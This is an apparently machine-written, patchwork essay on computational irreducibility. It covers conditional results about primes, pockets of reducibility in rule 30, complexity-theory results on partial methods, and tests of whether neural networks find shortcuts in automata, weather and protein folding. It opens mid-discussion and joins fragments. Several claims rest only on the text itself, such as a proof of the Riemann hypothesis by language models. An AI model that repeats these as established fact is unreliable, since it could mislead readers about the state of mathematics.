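- The primes up to x are almost equally divided among the remainders that can contain more than one prime. For a fixed divisor, each group's count differs from its estimate by only about √x, apart from logarithmic factors.
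- Emanuel Carneiro, Micah Milinovich and Kannan Soundararajan had shown in 2019 that the hypothesis puts the next prime after any prime p above 3 within 0.88 × √p × ln p. For p near a million, this is about 12,000.
- Miller's test never fails if one tries every a up to 2(ln N)², a limit that Eric Bach had derived in 1990 from the generalized hypothesis. For a 100-digit number this means about 106,000 values of a. The test then takes about d⁴ steps for a d-digit number, against d⁶ for AKS.

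Some conditional results on primes need a stronger hypothesis. The decimal for 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest period possible for 7, and Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that infinitely many primes reach their longest possible period. Christopher Hooley proved in 1967 that this follows from a version of the Riemann hypothesis for functions beyond the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's theorems do not cover those functions.

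The proof gives no new way to factor numbers. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) sums up the proof's consequences for cryptography as "nothing at all".

Wolfram wrote in 2018 that he would not be surprised if "a fair fraction" of the famous unsolved problems turned out to be "in effect undecidable", and he named the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. He meant undecidable in the logical sense, that the axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove a statement. He thought such statements were common even in ordinary mathematics, because searching for a proof is a computation and would usually be irreducible. This possibility has now been ruled out for the Riemann hypothesis.

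One proof does not refute a claim about a fair fraction of problems, and P versus NP is still open. But the claim is hard to test, because Wolfram also offered an explanation for why so much mathematics succeeds. He thinks mathematicians have in effect chosen questions that avoid undecidability, by building each layer of ideas on results already proved. Anyone can apply this explanation to a famous problem after someone solves it.

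The proof is a shortcut that no case-by-case check could replace. It covers infinitely many cases in seventeen million lines, and Alpöge expects other people to shorten it a great deal. Suppose someone had checked Schoenfeld's bound for x = 2,657, then 2,658, and so on. If the hypothesis were false, this check would eventually have found an x that breaks the bound. Because it is true, the check would have gone on forever without settling the question.

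### Finding the next prime

None of these results gives a quick way to find the next prime after a given one. *Prime Successors* (Lauritzen, 2025) conjectures that any general method must essentially do all the work of checking the numbers in between. In a 2026 paper, Lauritzen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the conjecture more precise.

Their main conjecture is that no Turing machine can find the next prime substantially faster than by testing one number after another, except possibly for a sparse set of starting primes. The exception is necessary because a program could store some answers in advance.

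The search that the conjecture uses as its standard is usually short. The average gap after a prime p is about ln p, which is about 14 near a million and 230 for a 100-digit prime, so the next 100-digit prime is typically about 115 odd numbers away. First discarding every number with a factor below 1,000 leaves about 19 to test fully for primality. Raising that limit as p grows reduces the work by a slowly growing factor, so the conjecture has to allow for savings of this size.

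Nobody has proved the conjecture about running time. A proof would have to show that a problem with a fast solution has no slightly faster one. Such a proof seems out of reach for the same reason as a proof about rule 30's centre column.

Goertzel and Lauritzen do prove a result about information. For most primes between a large number X and 2X, a program that knows X but not the prime needs about as many binary digits as ln X has to specify the gap to the next prime. More exactly, for any fixed c below 1, programs shorter than c times that length produce the right gap for a share of these primes that tends to zero as X grows.

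This is because no single gap is very common. Sieve methods show that any given gap follows at most about one prime in ln X, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly for some gaps. There are at most (ln X)ᶜ programs of the shorter length, and each outputs only one gap. Together they cover at most a share of roughly (ln X)ᶜ / ln X of the gaps, which tends to 0 as X grows.

It follows from the same fact that no short list of gaps covers a noticeable share of large enough primes. The chance that two random primes of similar size are followed by the same gap also tends to 0. Both results hold for runs of several consecutive gaps too, but the convergence is slow. Of the 78,497 gaps between primes below a million, 8,169 are 2, 8,143 are 4 and 13,549 are 6, so these three gaps account for 38% of the total.

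These theorems support the conjecture about running time less than they may seem to. A typical gap contains little information, less than eight binary digits for a 100-digit prime, and a program lacks that information only if it is not given the prime. Given a prime p, one short program finds the gap by testing p + 2, p + 4 and so on until it reaches the next prime. The theorems put no lower limit on the time needed to find the gap.

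Even if the conjecture is true, finding the next prime is easy for numbers of ordinary size. It becomes impractical only when each primality test is slow and the gaps between primes are long. For example, nobody knows which prime comes after 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, which was found in October 2024 and has about 41 million digits. The average gap between primes of that size is about 94 million.

No one has also proved that the search is always short. The bound of 0.88 × √p × ln p, now a theorem, still allows a search through about 2 × 10⁵² numbers for a 100-digit prime. Harald Cramér conjectured in the 1930s that the longest gaps are only about (ln p)², which would be about 53,000 for a prime of that size.

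The counting methods could also find the next prime, by locating the point where the count goes up by one, but this would take about √p steps, when testing the numbers after p directly would take only a handful of tests. Counting becomes useful over longer distances. From a prime near 10²⁴, the prime a million places further on is about 55 million numbers away, and testing those is far quicker than a count that takes about 10¹² steps. The prime 10¹⁵ places further on is about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ numbers away, so counting is faster.

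## Whether pockets of reducibility are inexhaustible

Mathematicians have been finding new shortcuts for questions about the primes for more than two thousand years. Wolfram now believes that every irreducible system has an endless supply of such shortcuts. In his 2002 book, he said only that nobody can know in advance how far reducibility will go in a particular system, so traditional methods are always worth trying.

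Wolfram (2023) later made a much stronger claim in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*. He wrote that any irreducible system must contain infinitely many pockets of reducibility, features that people can predict even though they can't predict the whole system. One of his examples is that the leftmost cell of a pattern will always be black, which is true of rule 30. He thinks inventions and discoveries will never end because the pockets never run out. In *Observer Theory* he says progress is therefore always possible in principle.

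In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram asserts without proof that there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility. He also describes them as inevitable in his 2026 essay *What Ultimately Is There?* and in the Wolfram Institute's *The Wolfram Physics Project*, a review of that project's first year.

The claim that pockets of reducibility are inexhaustible is trivially true if every easily answered question counts as a pocket. In rule 30, for example, we can ask the color of the cell one place outside the growing triangle, or two places outside, and so on, and the answer is always white. Any system has endlessly many questions like these, so the claim is interesting only under a stricter definition of "pocket".

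### Two arguments for the claim

We can reconstruct one argument from Wolfram's remark in *A New Kind of Science* that an irreducible infinite process cannot in general have a useful finite summary, because the summary would itself be a shortcut. If such a process had only finitely many pockets, a list of them would be a finite summary of everything anyone could quickly learn about it. Since an irreducible process has no finite summary, it must have infinitely many pockets.

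This argument fails because Wolfram's remark is about summaries of what the process does, whereas a list of pockets summarises what people can predict about it. Suppose the only predictable fact about some pattern were that its left edge stays black. The list would have one entry, but the colour of every other cell would be as hard to work out as before, so there would be no contradiction.

The argument also assumes that there is a definite number of pockets. Someone could split the fact about the left edge into one fact about even-numbered rows and another about odd-numbered rows, and keep splitting forever. Whether a system has one pocket or infinitely many then depends on how people describe it.

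Another difficulty is that nobody has proved that any system is irreducible in Zwirn's sense. A function that met his definition of strong irreducibility would have no shortcut to its exact value for any n, so strong irreducibility would rule out one kind of pocket.

A better argument starts from the fact that a universal system can run easy programs as well as hard ones. Some starting rows make rule 110 imitate a program that counts upwards in ones, others a program that counts in twos, and so on. Anyone who knows which program a row encodes can predict the outcome without running rule 110. So every universal system has infinitely many predictable starting states. If the Principle of Computational Equivalence is true, nearly every irreducible system is universal, so the argument covers nearly all of them. But it doesn't apply to a single run, such as rule 30 from one black cell, and its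 predictable cases are ones that someone has deliberately encoded.

### The edges of a growing pattern

For rule 30, a short proof shows that even this single run has infinitely many pockets, which are the diagonals parallel to the right edge of the pattern. The diagonals are numbered inwards from the edge, which is diagonal 0. Each new cell on diagonal d depends on three cells in the previous row. The left one lies on diagonal d, the middle one on diagonal d − 1 and the right one on diagonal d − 2. Under rule 30, the colour on diagonal d therefore changes if at least one of the middle and right cells was black, and otherwise stays the same.

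The edge itself is always black, so diagonals 1 and 2 change colour at every step. They are black at the same steps, so diagonal 3 changes at every second step and its colours repeat in the order white, white, black, black. More generally, suppose all the diagonals further out repeat every P steps. Then the next diagonal changes colour the same number of times in every P steps. If that number is even, it also repeats every P steps, and if it is odd, it repeats every 2P steps. So every diagonal has a fixed period. Once we know a diagonal's period, we can find the colour of its cell in row n by dividing n by the period and looking up the remainder.

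A similar proof works for every one-dimensional cellular automaton that starts with finitely many non-white cells. A cell on a diagonal has finitely many possible colours, so if the cells that influence it eventually repeat, it must eventually repeat too. This proves a version of Wolfram's claim for a large family of systems. But the proof doesn't use irreducibility, so it works for rule 90 too. And in automata whose patterns grow slowly, the diagonals may be entirely white.

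These pockets don't help predict the centre column, which crosses a new diagonal in every row. The first thousand diagonals cover all of row 499 but only about 0.05% of row one million.

### A list that anyone can extend

Some pockets concern the whole future of a process. Waiting cannot show that a program will run forever, but a proof sometimes can. For example, a program that only counts upwards will never stop. A pocket here is a set of programs that some method correctly identifies as never stopping, and the question is whether one method could identify every program that never stops.

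No method can, and a simple procedure always produces a program that the method has missed. Suppose L is a program that lists other programs, possibly infinitely many, and every program it lists really does run forever. Write a new program E that does the following:

1. E runs L and watches the list.
2. If E's own text appears in the list, E stops.
3. If the list comes to an end, E goes on forever doing nothing.

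(Step 2 is possible because a program can be written to reconstruct its own text.) If E were in the list, E would stop. But L lists only programs that never stop, so E is not in the list. Since E stops only if it finds itself there, E runs forever. E is therefore a never-stopping program that L does not list.

We can now add E to the list and repeat the procedure to get another missing program, and so on without end. Logicians call a set productive if a mechanical procedure can extend any correct list of its members in this way. The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, which Wolfram gives in his notes. Because rule 110 can imitate any program, the set of starting rows from which a suitably chosen pattern never appears is also productive.

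This is good support for the claim that pockets are inexhaustible, if a pocket is a set of cases that a correct method can settle. But the procedure works only if L makes no mistakes, and no algorithm can check this for every L. The new cases are also very artificial. E only searches for itself in L's list, so nobody would have wondered about E without having L. And the result concerns whether something ever happens, so it doesn't show whether there are endless shortcuts to the state after n steps.

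### Adding filler to a hard problem

Studying shortcuts requires a limit on time, and complexity theorists usually call a method fast if the number of steps it takes is at most polynomial in the length of the question. A partial method is a fast method that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is never wrong. If no fast method answers every question in a problem, every partial method must leave infinitely many unsettled. If one left only finitely many, adding a table of their answers would turn it into a fast method that answers every question.

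Orponen, Russo and Schöning (1986) showed in *Optimal approximations and polynomially levelable sets* that many natural hard problems have no best partial method. For any such method, another one settles infinitely many more questions. They call these problems polynomially levelable.

The proof uses padding, which means adding filler that makes a question longer without changing the answer. One example is the question of whether a program stops within t steps, with t written in digits. By the time hierarchy theorem, no fast method answers this for all programs. A programmer can add any number of lines that the program never reaches without changing the answer.

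Let M be a partial method for this problem. For each question that M leaves unsettled, we can make copies with different amounts of filler, each up to twice the original length.

Suppose that, for infinitely many of the unsettled questions, M settles at least one of the copies. Then we can improve M by running it on the copies whenever it fails on the original. There are few copies and none is much longer than the question, so the new method is still fast. It settles infinitely many questions that M did not.

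Otherwise, M settles a copy for only finitely many of the unsettled questions. Pick an unsettled question q that is longer than all these exceptions. M settles none of q's copies. The longest copy is also an unsettled question longer than all the exceptions, so M settles none of that copy's copies, and so on. M therefore fails on q with any amount of filler. To improve M, find the answer to q once by running the program for t steps, and store it. The new method strips the filler from each question it receives and gives the stored answer if q is left.

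The same trick works for the 3-SAT problem. One can add a condition such as "d is true or d is false or a is true", which every choice of values satisfies. But for 3-SAT the conclusion depends on the assumption that P differs from NP, because otherwise a fast method would settle every case.

The theorem fits Wolfram's claim better than the result about programs that run forever, because it concerns speed and each improvement settles infinitely many new cases. It is also stronger in one way than the versions of Blum's theorem described in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), in which a new algorithm is faster for infinitely many inputs but possibly slower for the rest. With padding, the theorem's new method still settles everything the old one did and is still fast.

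But the gain may be tiny. A sensible programmer would make M strip filler first. M would then treat all copies of a question alike, so if it failed on one, it would fail on all of them. Each improvement would add only the stored answer to one question, counted infinitely many times because of the filler.

### Questions with only finitely many provable answers

Other theorems limit what any method can do. A string of 0s and 1s is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. At least one string of every length is incompressible, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs. Nearly all strings are close to incompressible, since fewer than one in 500 can be printed by a program ten or more digits shorter.

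Any correct method can identify only finitely many incompressible strings, which are strings that no program shorter than the string itself can print. Suppose L is a program of 10,000 digits that lists only incompressible strings. A second program could run L until it lists a string of more than a million digits, then print that string. The second program would need only a little more than 10,000 digits, so the string would not be incompressible, which is a contradiction. L therefore never lists a string that long. The same argument rules out any string much longer than L, which leaves only finitely many.

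Logicians call an infinite set immune if no program can list infinitely many of its members without also listing something outside the set. *Resource Bounded Immunity and Simplicity* traces the idea to Emil Post's work in the mid-1940s.

No mechanical procedure can keep extending a list of incompressible strings, although one can do this for a list of programs that run forever. Any correct method for identifying incompressible strings can be made longer to identify more of them by building a few in, but there is no general way to find out which strings to build in.

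This is a counterexample to the idea that every hard question has an endless supply of provable answers of each kind. There are still endless pockets among the compressible strings. Finding a shorter program that prints a string proves that the string is compressible, and a computer that runs all programs in parallel will eventually find every compressible string.

### Problems with no infinite pocket

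Some yes-or-no problems have no infinite pocket of reducibility, either among the questions whose answer is yes or among those whose answer is no. Complexity theorists call a problem P-bi-immune if any polynomial-time method that is never wrong, but may leave questions unanswered, settles only finitely many of them. In 1994 Elvira Mayordomo proved that almost every problem solvable in exponential time is P-bi-immune. Exponential time here means at most 2ᶜⁿ steps on questions of n digits, for some fixed c.

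"Almost every" here means all but a negligible collection, as defined by a betting game. A gambler goes through all possible questions in a fixed order and, before learning each answer, may stake any part of their money on "yes" or "no" at even odds. The gambler's strategy may take at most about 2ᵏⁿ steps for a question of n digits, for some fixed k. A collection of problems is negligible if one strategy makes unlimited money on every problem in it. *Nondeterminisic Sublinear Time Has Measure 0 in P* (2018) describes this as a generalisation of Lebesgue measure, the standard way of measuring the size of sets of numbers.

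The collection of all exponential-time problems is not negligible, which *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* lists among the basic properties of this measure. For any betting strategy, we can define a problem whose answers are always the opposite of the gambler's bets. Finding the answers only requires running the strategy, so the problem can be solved in exponential time, and the gambler never makes money on it.

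Mayordomo proved that the problems that are not P-bi-immune are negligible. To see why, suppose the gambler lists all fast methods, including those that are sometimes wrong, and divides the starting money among them, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. Whenever a method outputs "yes" or "no", the gambler bets that method's whole share on its answer. When it outputs "don't know", the gambler bets none of its share.

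A method that makes a mistake loses its share. But if a method is always right about a problem and settles infinitely many questions, its share doubles infinitely often. For example, the tenth method starts with 1/1,024 of the money, and after thirty correct answers its share is about a million times the gambler's starting money. This one strategy therefore makes unlimited money on every problem that has an infinite pocket. The gambler has enough time to use it because, once n is large, running the first n methods on a question of n digits takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

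If pockets are sets of cases, this is strong evidence against the claim that hard problems always have infinitely many. But the hard problems people care about often do have an infinite pocket. Any problem that allows padding has one, consisting of a single question with different amounts of filler. Leonard Berman proved in 1976 that every complete problem in exponential time has one too. A problem is complete if every other problem in exponential time can quickly be translated into it. Berman's result agrees with the argument from universality, since complete problems are general enough to contain all the others.

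Finding the nth cell of rule 30's centre column is also an exponential-time problem, because running the rule takes about n² steps and n has only about log n digits. But Mayordomo's theorem does not suggest that this column lacks pockets, because the column is not typical in the relevant sense. A further result in *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* implies that, for any fixed c, the problems solvable in 2ᶜᵏ steps on k-digit inputs form a negligible collection, and rule 30's column belongs to such a collection. The proven results about the column leave open whether some fast method could settle infinitely many of its cells, even if those cells are very thinly scattered.

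### The part that no fast method reaches

In 1975 Nancy Lynch considered problems that some algorithm solves but no fast one does. She proved that each has an infinite set of questions, now known as a complexity core, on which every fast method fails with only finitely many exceptions. Even if such a problem has endless pockets of reducibility, each pocket therefore contains only finitely many questions from the core.

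In a simplified version of the proof, we number all the partial methods that are never wrong about the problem. We choose a question that method 1 does not settle, then a different one that neither method 1 nor method 2 settles, then a third that none of the first three settles, and so on. Such a question always exists because the first k methods together make up one partial method, which must leave infinitely many questions unsettled since the problem has no fast solution. The chosen questions form a core because method k can settle at most the k − 1 questions chosen before its turn. Lynch's result is stronger because an algorithm can recognise the questions in her core.

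For the problem of whether a program stops within t steps, padding gives an endless series of methods, each of which settles infinitely many more questions than the last. But each method settles only finitely many questions in the core, so all but finitely many of the questions it adds lie outside the core.

There are also problems whose pockets run out. One can be built from any P-bi-immune problem whose questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the new problem, every even-numbered question has the answer "yes", and question 2k − 1 has the same answer as question k of the old problem. One fast method settles all the even-numbered questions, but any fast method settles at most finitely many of the odd-numbered ones. No fast method can therefore improve on the first by more than a finite number of cases, so the problem has in effect just one pocket.

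| Problem | Does a fast method settle infinitely many questions? | Can every fast method be extended to infinitely many more? | Which questions form a core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a program stops within t steps | Yes | Yes | Some of them |
| A typical exponential-time problem | No | No | All of them |
| The problem that is easy on even numbers | Yes | No | The odd-numbered ones |

### Cases and features

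Whether these theorems describe what Wolfram means by a pocket is a matter of interpretation. They concern one yes-or-no question asked about infinitely many cases, while Wolfram usually writes about different features of one system, as when he says that people will always be able to identify specific features they can predict. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* similarly points out that complexity theory classifies problems by how running time grows with input length, so it does not assign a class to a machine with a single fixed input, even though one can still ask whether that machine's run is irreducible.

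Even a system built to be very unpredictable can have a predictable feature. A machine could work out the answers to a P-bi-immune problem one after another and show the nth answer in a fixed cell at a scheduled step. No fast method can predict more than finitely many of the answers, but anyone can predict when each one will appear, because the schedule follows a simple formula. Wolfram could reasonably call the schedule a pocket of reducibility.

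Averages give a more general reason to expect predictable features. Suppose 51% of the cells in a long column are black. A gambler who bets 1% of their current money on black at every step, at even odds, would multiply it by about three million over 100,000 cells. So if no quick strategy can make unlimited money from a column, the share of black cells must approach one half. By the same reasoning, each of the eight possible blocks of three cells must turn up one-eighth of the time, and similar predictions hold for blocks of every other length. These infinitely many predictions are correct because the column has no pattern that a quick strategy can exploit.

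This suggests the most convincing argument for some form of the claim. If the gambler has much less time than it takes to run the process, but some strategy still makes unlimited money, the process has a regularity that people could use. If no strategy does, the process's averages are predictable, so there is something to predict in either case. Wolfram makes a related point in *What Ultimately Is There?*, saying that irreducible motion produces a "uniform effective randomness" that lets people describe a fluid in bulk. But the argument doesn't establish all that he claims, because a winning strategy guarantees only one regularity, and predictable averages don't make individual cells predictable. For rule 30's centre column, nobody has even proved that the colours are evenly split.

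### Whether endless pockets need be useful

None of these results guarantees that the next pocket will concern anything people want to know. Wolfram accepts this, writing in *Can AI Solve Science?* that it is unclear how significant the pockets might be "in things we care about". For example, there may be no shortcut for predicting whether it will rain tomorrow, and then someone has to do the full computation. In his 2023 essay, he also allows that people might not care about the computations that remain, in which case machines could one day do everything people care about.

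The proofs give concrete reasons for this doubt. The program E answers a question that exists only because of the list it extends. Padding can turn one stored answer into answers for infinitely many cases, but they are all essentially the same question. Rule 30 has infinitely many diagonals, but they bring us no closer to predicting the centre column.

If one question has endlessly many pockets that don't overlap, the later pockets must also cover smaller and smaller shares of its cases. If each new method settled at least 1% of the cases of every length, and none that an earlier method had settled, no cases would be left after at most a hundred methods. A small share can still be useful if it contains the cases people happen to ask about, but nothing in the theorems makes this likely.

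There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so a person or machine that cannot hold longer ones will eventually run out of new methods to try. Padding avoids this limit only by making the method longer each time, since it has to store another answer. In his study of very small Turing machines, Wolfram found computations that no other program in the class does faster. He describes human observers as having finite minds, which suggests that their pockets could run out. In *Observer Theory* he replies that people extend their reach by inventing new measuring devices and new methods of analysis.

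But in practice, a finite supply could be as good as an endless one. About 10 to the power 1,431 different strings of a thousand characters can be made from 26 letters and a space. Even if only a minuscule fraction of them are questions with undiscovered shortcuts, people will never get through them all. The future of science depends on how many of the remaining pockets are useful and how hard they are to find, which have little to do with whether the supply is infinite.

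Knowing that a pocket of reducibility exists does not provide a way to find it. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Metaphysics* lists identifying reducible pockets as an open problem for the ruliad, Wolfram's name for the combined result of all possible computations. Mathematicians have found a series of shortcuts they wanted for the primes, but more than forty years of work on rule 30 has produced no sizeable shortcut for its centre column.

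## Whether machine learning finds shortcuts that people missed

People may have missed shortcuts because they mostly look for regularities they can see in a picture or write as a formula. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, sometimes millions, until its outputs match a set of examples, so the network might pick up a regularity that nobody has described. If training doesn't produce a shortcut, the system may not have one.

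A failed search is stronger evidence that no shortcut exists when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose the probability that a system has a shortcut is 50%. If a search would find an existing shortcut 90% of the time, its failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, failure lowers the probability only to about 49%.

### Wolfram's experiments

In *Can AI Solve Science?* Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million runs of one cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. The network received the first half of each run and predicted the rest. On new runs, it was mostly right where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere it often got the rough shape but lost the details, and once a prediction went slightly wrong, the later ones got worse. More training helped, but the gains seemed to be levelling off. Wolfram could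 not rule out more sudden drops in error, though, because some had already happened during training.

He also gave a simpler network the starting positions and velocities of three bodies under gravity and trained it to produce their whole paths at once. It did fairly well on simple paths but worse as they became more complicated. He called its apparent failure "another piece of evidence for computational irreducibility" in the three-body problem.

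The automaton network's failure is poor evidence that no shortcut exists, because the network also missed a method that certainly exists, which is to run the rule. Running the rule on a row of 64 cells for 64 steps takes 4,096 cell updates, far less arithmetic than the network does if it uses each of its 800,000 parameters at least once. The network's 59 layers may be too few to carry out 64 steps one after another, but in that case the failure is due to its design.

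Rule 90, which has a shortcut, would make a good control. After 63 steps, each of its cells is the sum modulo 2 of 64 starting cells. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the usual training method is very bad at learning such sums if it has to discover which cells to add, because the signal that guides each adjustment is almost the same whichever cells matter. A network might therefore fail on rule 90 in much the same way as on rule 30.

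The three-body result has a similar weakness. Close encounters between the bodies magnify small errors, so a slightly inaccurate network will do badly on complicated paths whether or not a shortcut exists. Wolfram thinks this sensitivity is not the main problem, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of lacking a shortcut. Philip Breen and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network could predict three-body motion up to 100 million times faster than a very precise simulation. They considered only equal masses that start at rest in a plane, over a short fixed period, so their network is not a general shortcut either.

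### The same automaton with different networks

More recent experiments show that results depend heavily on the network. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around and a family of 262,144 rules that includes the Game of Life. A network saw eight successive grids and had to predict the next eight. They counted a run as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

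One standard network got 96.3% of cells right under rules it had not met in training, but only 18.9% of runs. Even 99.9% accuracy per cell would spoil about two runs in five, if the errors were independent. Guo and Liu then changed how information moved through several networks without changing their basic design:

| Task | Change | Correct runs before | Correct runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life, transformer | Label each cell by row and column, not by its place in one long line | 39.1% | 100% |
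| Unfamiliar rules, transformer | Attach to each cell its neighbourhood from the previous grid | 25.8% | 99.9% |
| Game of Life, diffusion model | Finish each grid before starting the next | 42.2% | 99.9% |

Larger transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, did not reliably do better. Standard transformers with four, six and eight layers completed 85.6%, 37.3% and 52.7% of runs under unfamiliar rules. A specially structured transformer completed every run with only 2,600 parameters, compared with 6.6 million in the eight-layer model.

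In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), a network trained on video needed far fewer examples than a language model to learn automata similar to the Game of Life. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier work by Springer and Kenyon, in which standard networks could not reliably learn even a single step of the Game of Life unless they were much wider than the rule requires. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that leading networks' errors remain well above the smallest possible error on some sequences for which researchers can calculate that minimum.

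### Learning the rule without learning to skip steps

The successful networks in these experiments learned to carry out one step and repeat it. This is not a shortcut, because running such a network takes more work than running the rule itself. The transformers in *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) can work out an unfamiliar rule from examples and apply it almost without error. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained on 32-cell rows of rule 110 predicted the next row perfectly, even for longer rows.

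Neural networks do much worse when they have to skip steps. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), all the models tested were more accurate when they produced two, three or four steps in order than when they jumped straight to the last one. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that networks deep enough to predict one step almost perfectly were not deep enough to predict several. The same study had language models play a game that was really a cellular automaton, and they did worse on rules from Wolfram's more complex classes. Wolfram would expect this, although those classes include rule 90, which has a known shortcut.

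*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-layer network on four unrelated rows of 24 cells, asking for the first cell of each after 32 steps of rule 110. The network had to process each row before seeing the next and could not look back at earlier rows. After nearly five billion tokens of training, it got all four cells right about 10% of the time. If cells are black as often as in rule 110's usual background (four in seven), always answering "black" would succeed about 11% of the time. Letting the network process each row three or four times before moving on raised its success rate above 30%.

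There are only about 17 million different rows of 24 cells, so by then the network had seen each one about a dozen times on average. A table with every answer would fit into two megabytes. So the network did not fail because it had too few examples or because this task had no quick method. Lee and colleagues say that failure within a fixed training budget does not show that a network could never learn the task.

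There is also a theoretical reason to expect these failures. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of successive operations, however wide the layers are. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems solvable in polynomial time cannot be greatly sped up by parallel computing. If they are right, no network of fixed depth and reasonable width can predict Rule 110, which is P-complete, for rows of every length. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to the motion of many bodies and other tasks in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They add that the argument covers only the hardest cases and that approximate answers may still take little computation.

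But P-completeness does not directly set a minimum for the total work, so there could still be a shortcut whose steps must be done in order. A fixed-depth network could not use it, so its failure to predict the process would not show that the process is irreducible.

### Weather forecasts

Learned models now compete with simulation in weather forecasting. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion step by step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses boxes about 9 km wide and steps of a few minutes. Google DeepMind compared ECMWF's forecasts with those of GraphCast, a model that had learned from 39 years of past weather. At the time, a ten-day ECMWF forecast took about an hour on a cluster with more than 11,000 processor cores.

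GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised processor. DeepMind reported in 2023 that it was more accurate than ECMWF's model on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

Weather services soon began to use such models. ECMWF has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and reported that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025, reporting that its learned model used 0.3% of the computing resources of its main physics-based model but was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues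 found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model was still better than leading learned models at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

These models need much less computing than physics-based ones, but the speedup does not grow with the length of the forecast. GraphCast takes twice as many steps to forecast twenty days as it does to forecast ten. It uses larger time steps and larger grid boxes than the physics-based model, which makes it an approximate form of coarse-graining. The speedup is very useful to forecasters, but it does not count as a shortcut because it is a constant factor.

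The models' predictions are also coarse. GraphCast's training penalised the square of each error. If a storm might pass 100 km north or 100 km south of a city, a faint smear covering both paths scores better on average than a sharp storm on one of them, so GraphCast's long-range forecasts are too smooth. Newer models avoid this by producing many separate forecasts. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors in the starting state grew far too slowly in another learned model, Pangu-Weather. It could forecast large weather systems well without reproducing the fine-scale motion.

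A learned model can also beat a simulation because the simulation is inaccurate. Physics-based weather models have to approximate clouds smaller than their grid boxes, and a model trained on past weather can learn to correct the resulting errors. So GraphCast's lead does not mean it found a faster way to solve the exact equations.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Simulations that follow every atom advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Many proteins take about a millisecond or longer to fold, so simulating them takes at least a trillion steps. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating the folding. In a 2020 competition on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less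 than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 uses information that the simulation does not have, namely the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two parts of the chain touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often occurs together with a compensating mutation in the other, so the related sequences contain clues about which parts touch. Accuracy falls sharply when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences.

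Prediction is also easier because only the protein's final shape matters. Similarly, a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and one can find the bottom without tracing the ball's path. Evolution tends to keep proteins that reliably reach a useful shape, so their final shapes may be much easier to predict than the folding itself.

AlphaFold does less well on proteins that don't settle into a single shape. Some have long stretches with no fixed shape, and others switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues reported in 2024 that versions of AlphaFold found both shapes for only 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in its training data. For switching proteins that were not in the training data, they found both shapes for one in seven, even after generating hundreds of thousands of predictions.

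Protein structure is the best example so far of machine learning finding a shortcut that people missed, since researchers had looked for a way to predict it from the sequence for about fifty years. Wolfram allows that AlphaFold has probably found pockets of reducibility that nobody knew about, but he suspects that its success is partly due to people judging it by the general shape and not the position of every atom. In his examples, the predictions are good for simple structures and often much less good for complicated ones. However, an error below one ångström means a much closer match than a general resemblance, and laboratories use these predictions to interpret their own measurements.

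### Guesses from examples and proofs

Anything a network learns from examples is a guess about other cases, and such guesses can fail. Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026) describes a four-state Turing machine that adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62. Anyone who had seen only those results would expect 64 for the input 63, but the machine gives 72.

He also describes automata that seem to double a block of n cells. One has worked in every test up to n = 100,000, but he has no proof that it always will. Another looks just as messy, but he found an argument that it works for every n. Its pattern lies behind a boundary that can only stay in place or move left. Behind the boundary, the cells follow rule 122, under which a pattern never dies out. The boundary would stop for good only if the pattern died out, so it keeps moving left into the pattern until the run settles.

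Wolfram calls proofs like this pockets of reducibility, because a finite proof covers infinitely many cases. A network that predicts cells from pictures would not produce such a proof, but a language model that writes proofs might.

In 2024 Wolfram expected problems at the frontiers of mathematics to run into irreducibility, making it "hard for AI to help too much". This forecast was wrong. By October 2026, Etingof and Gerovitch had written in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models could produce a decent mathematical result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour with little or no human help. The models' results include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

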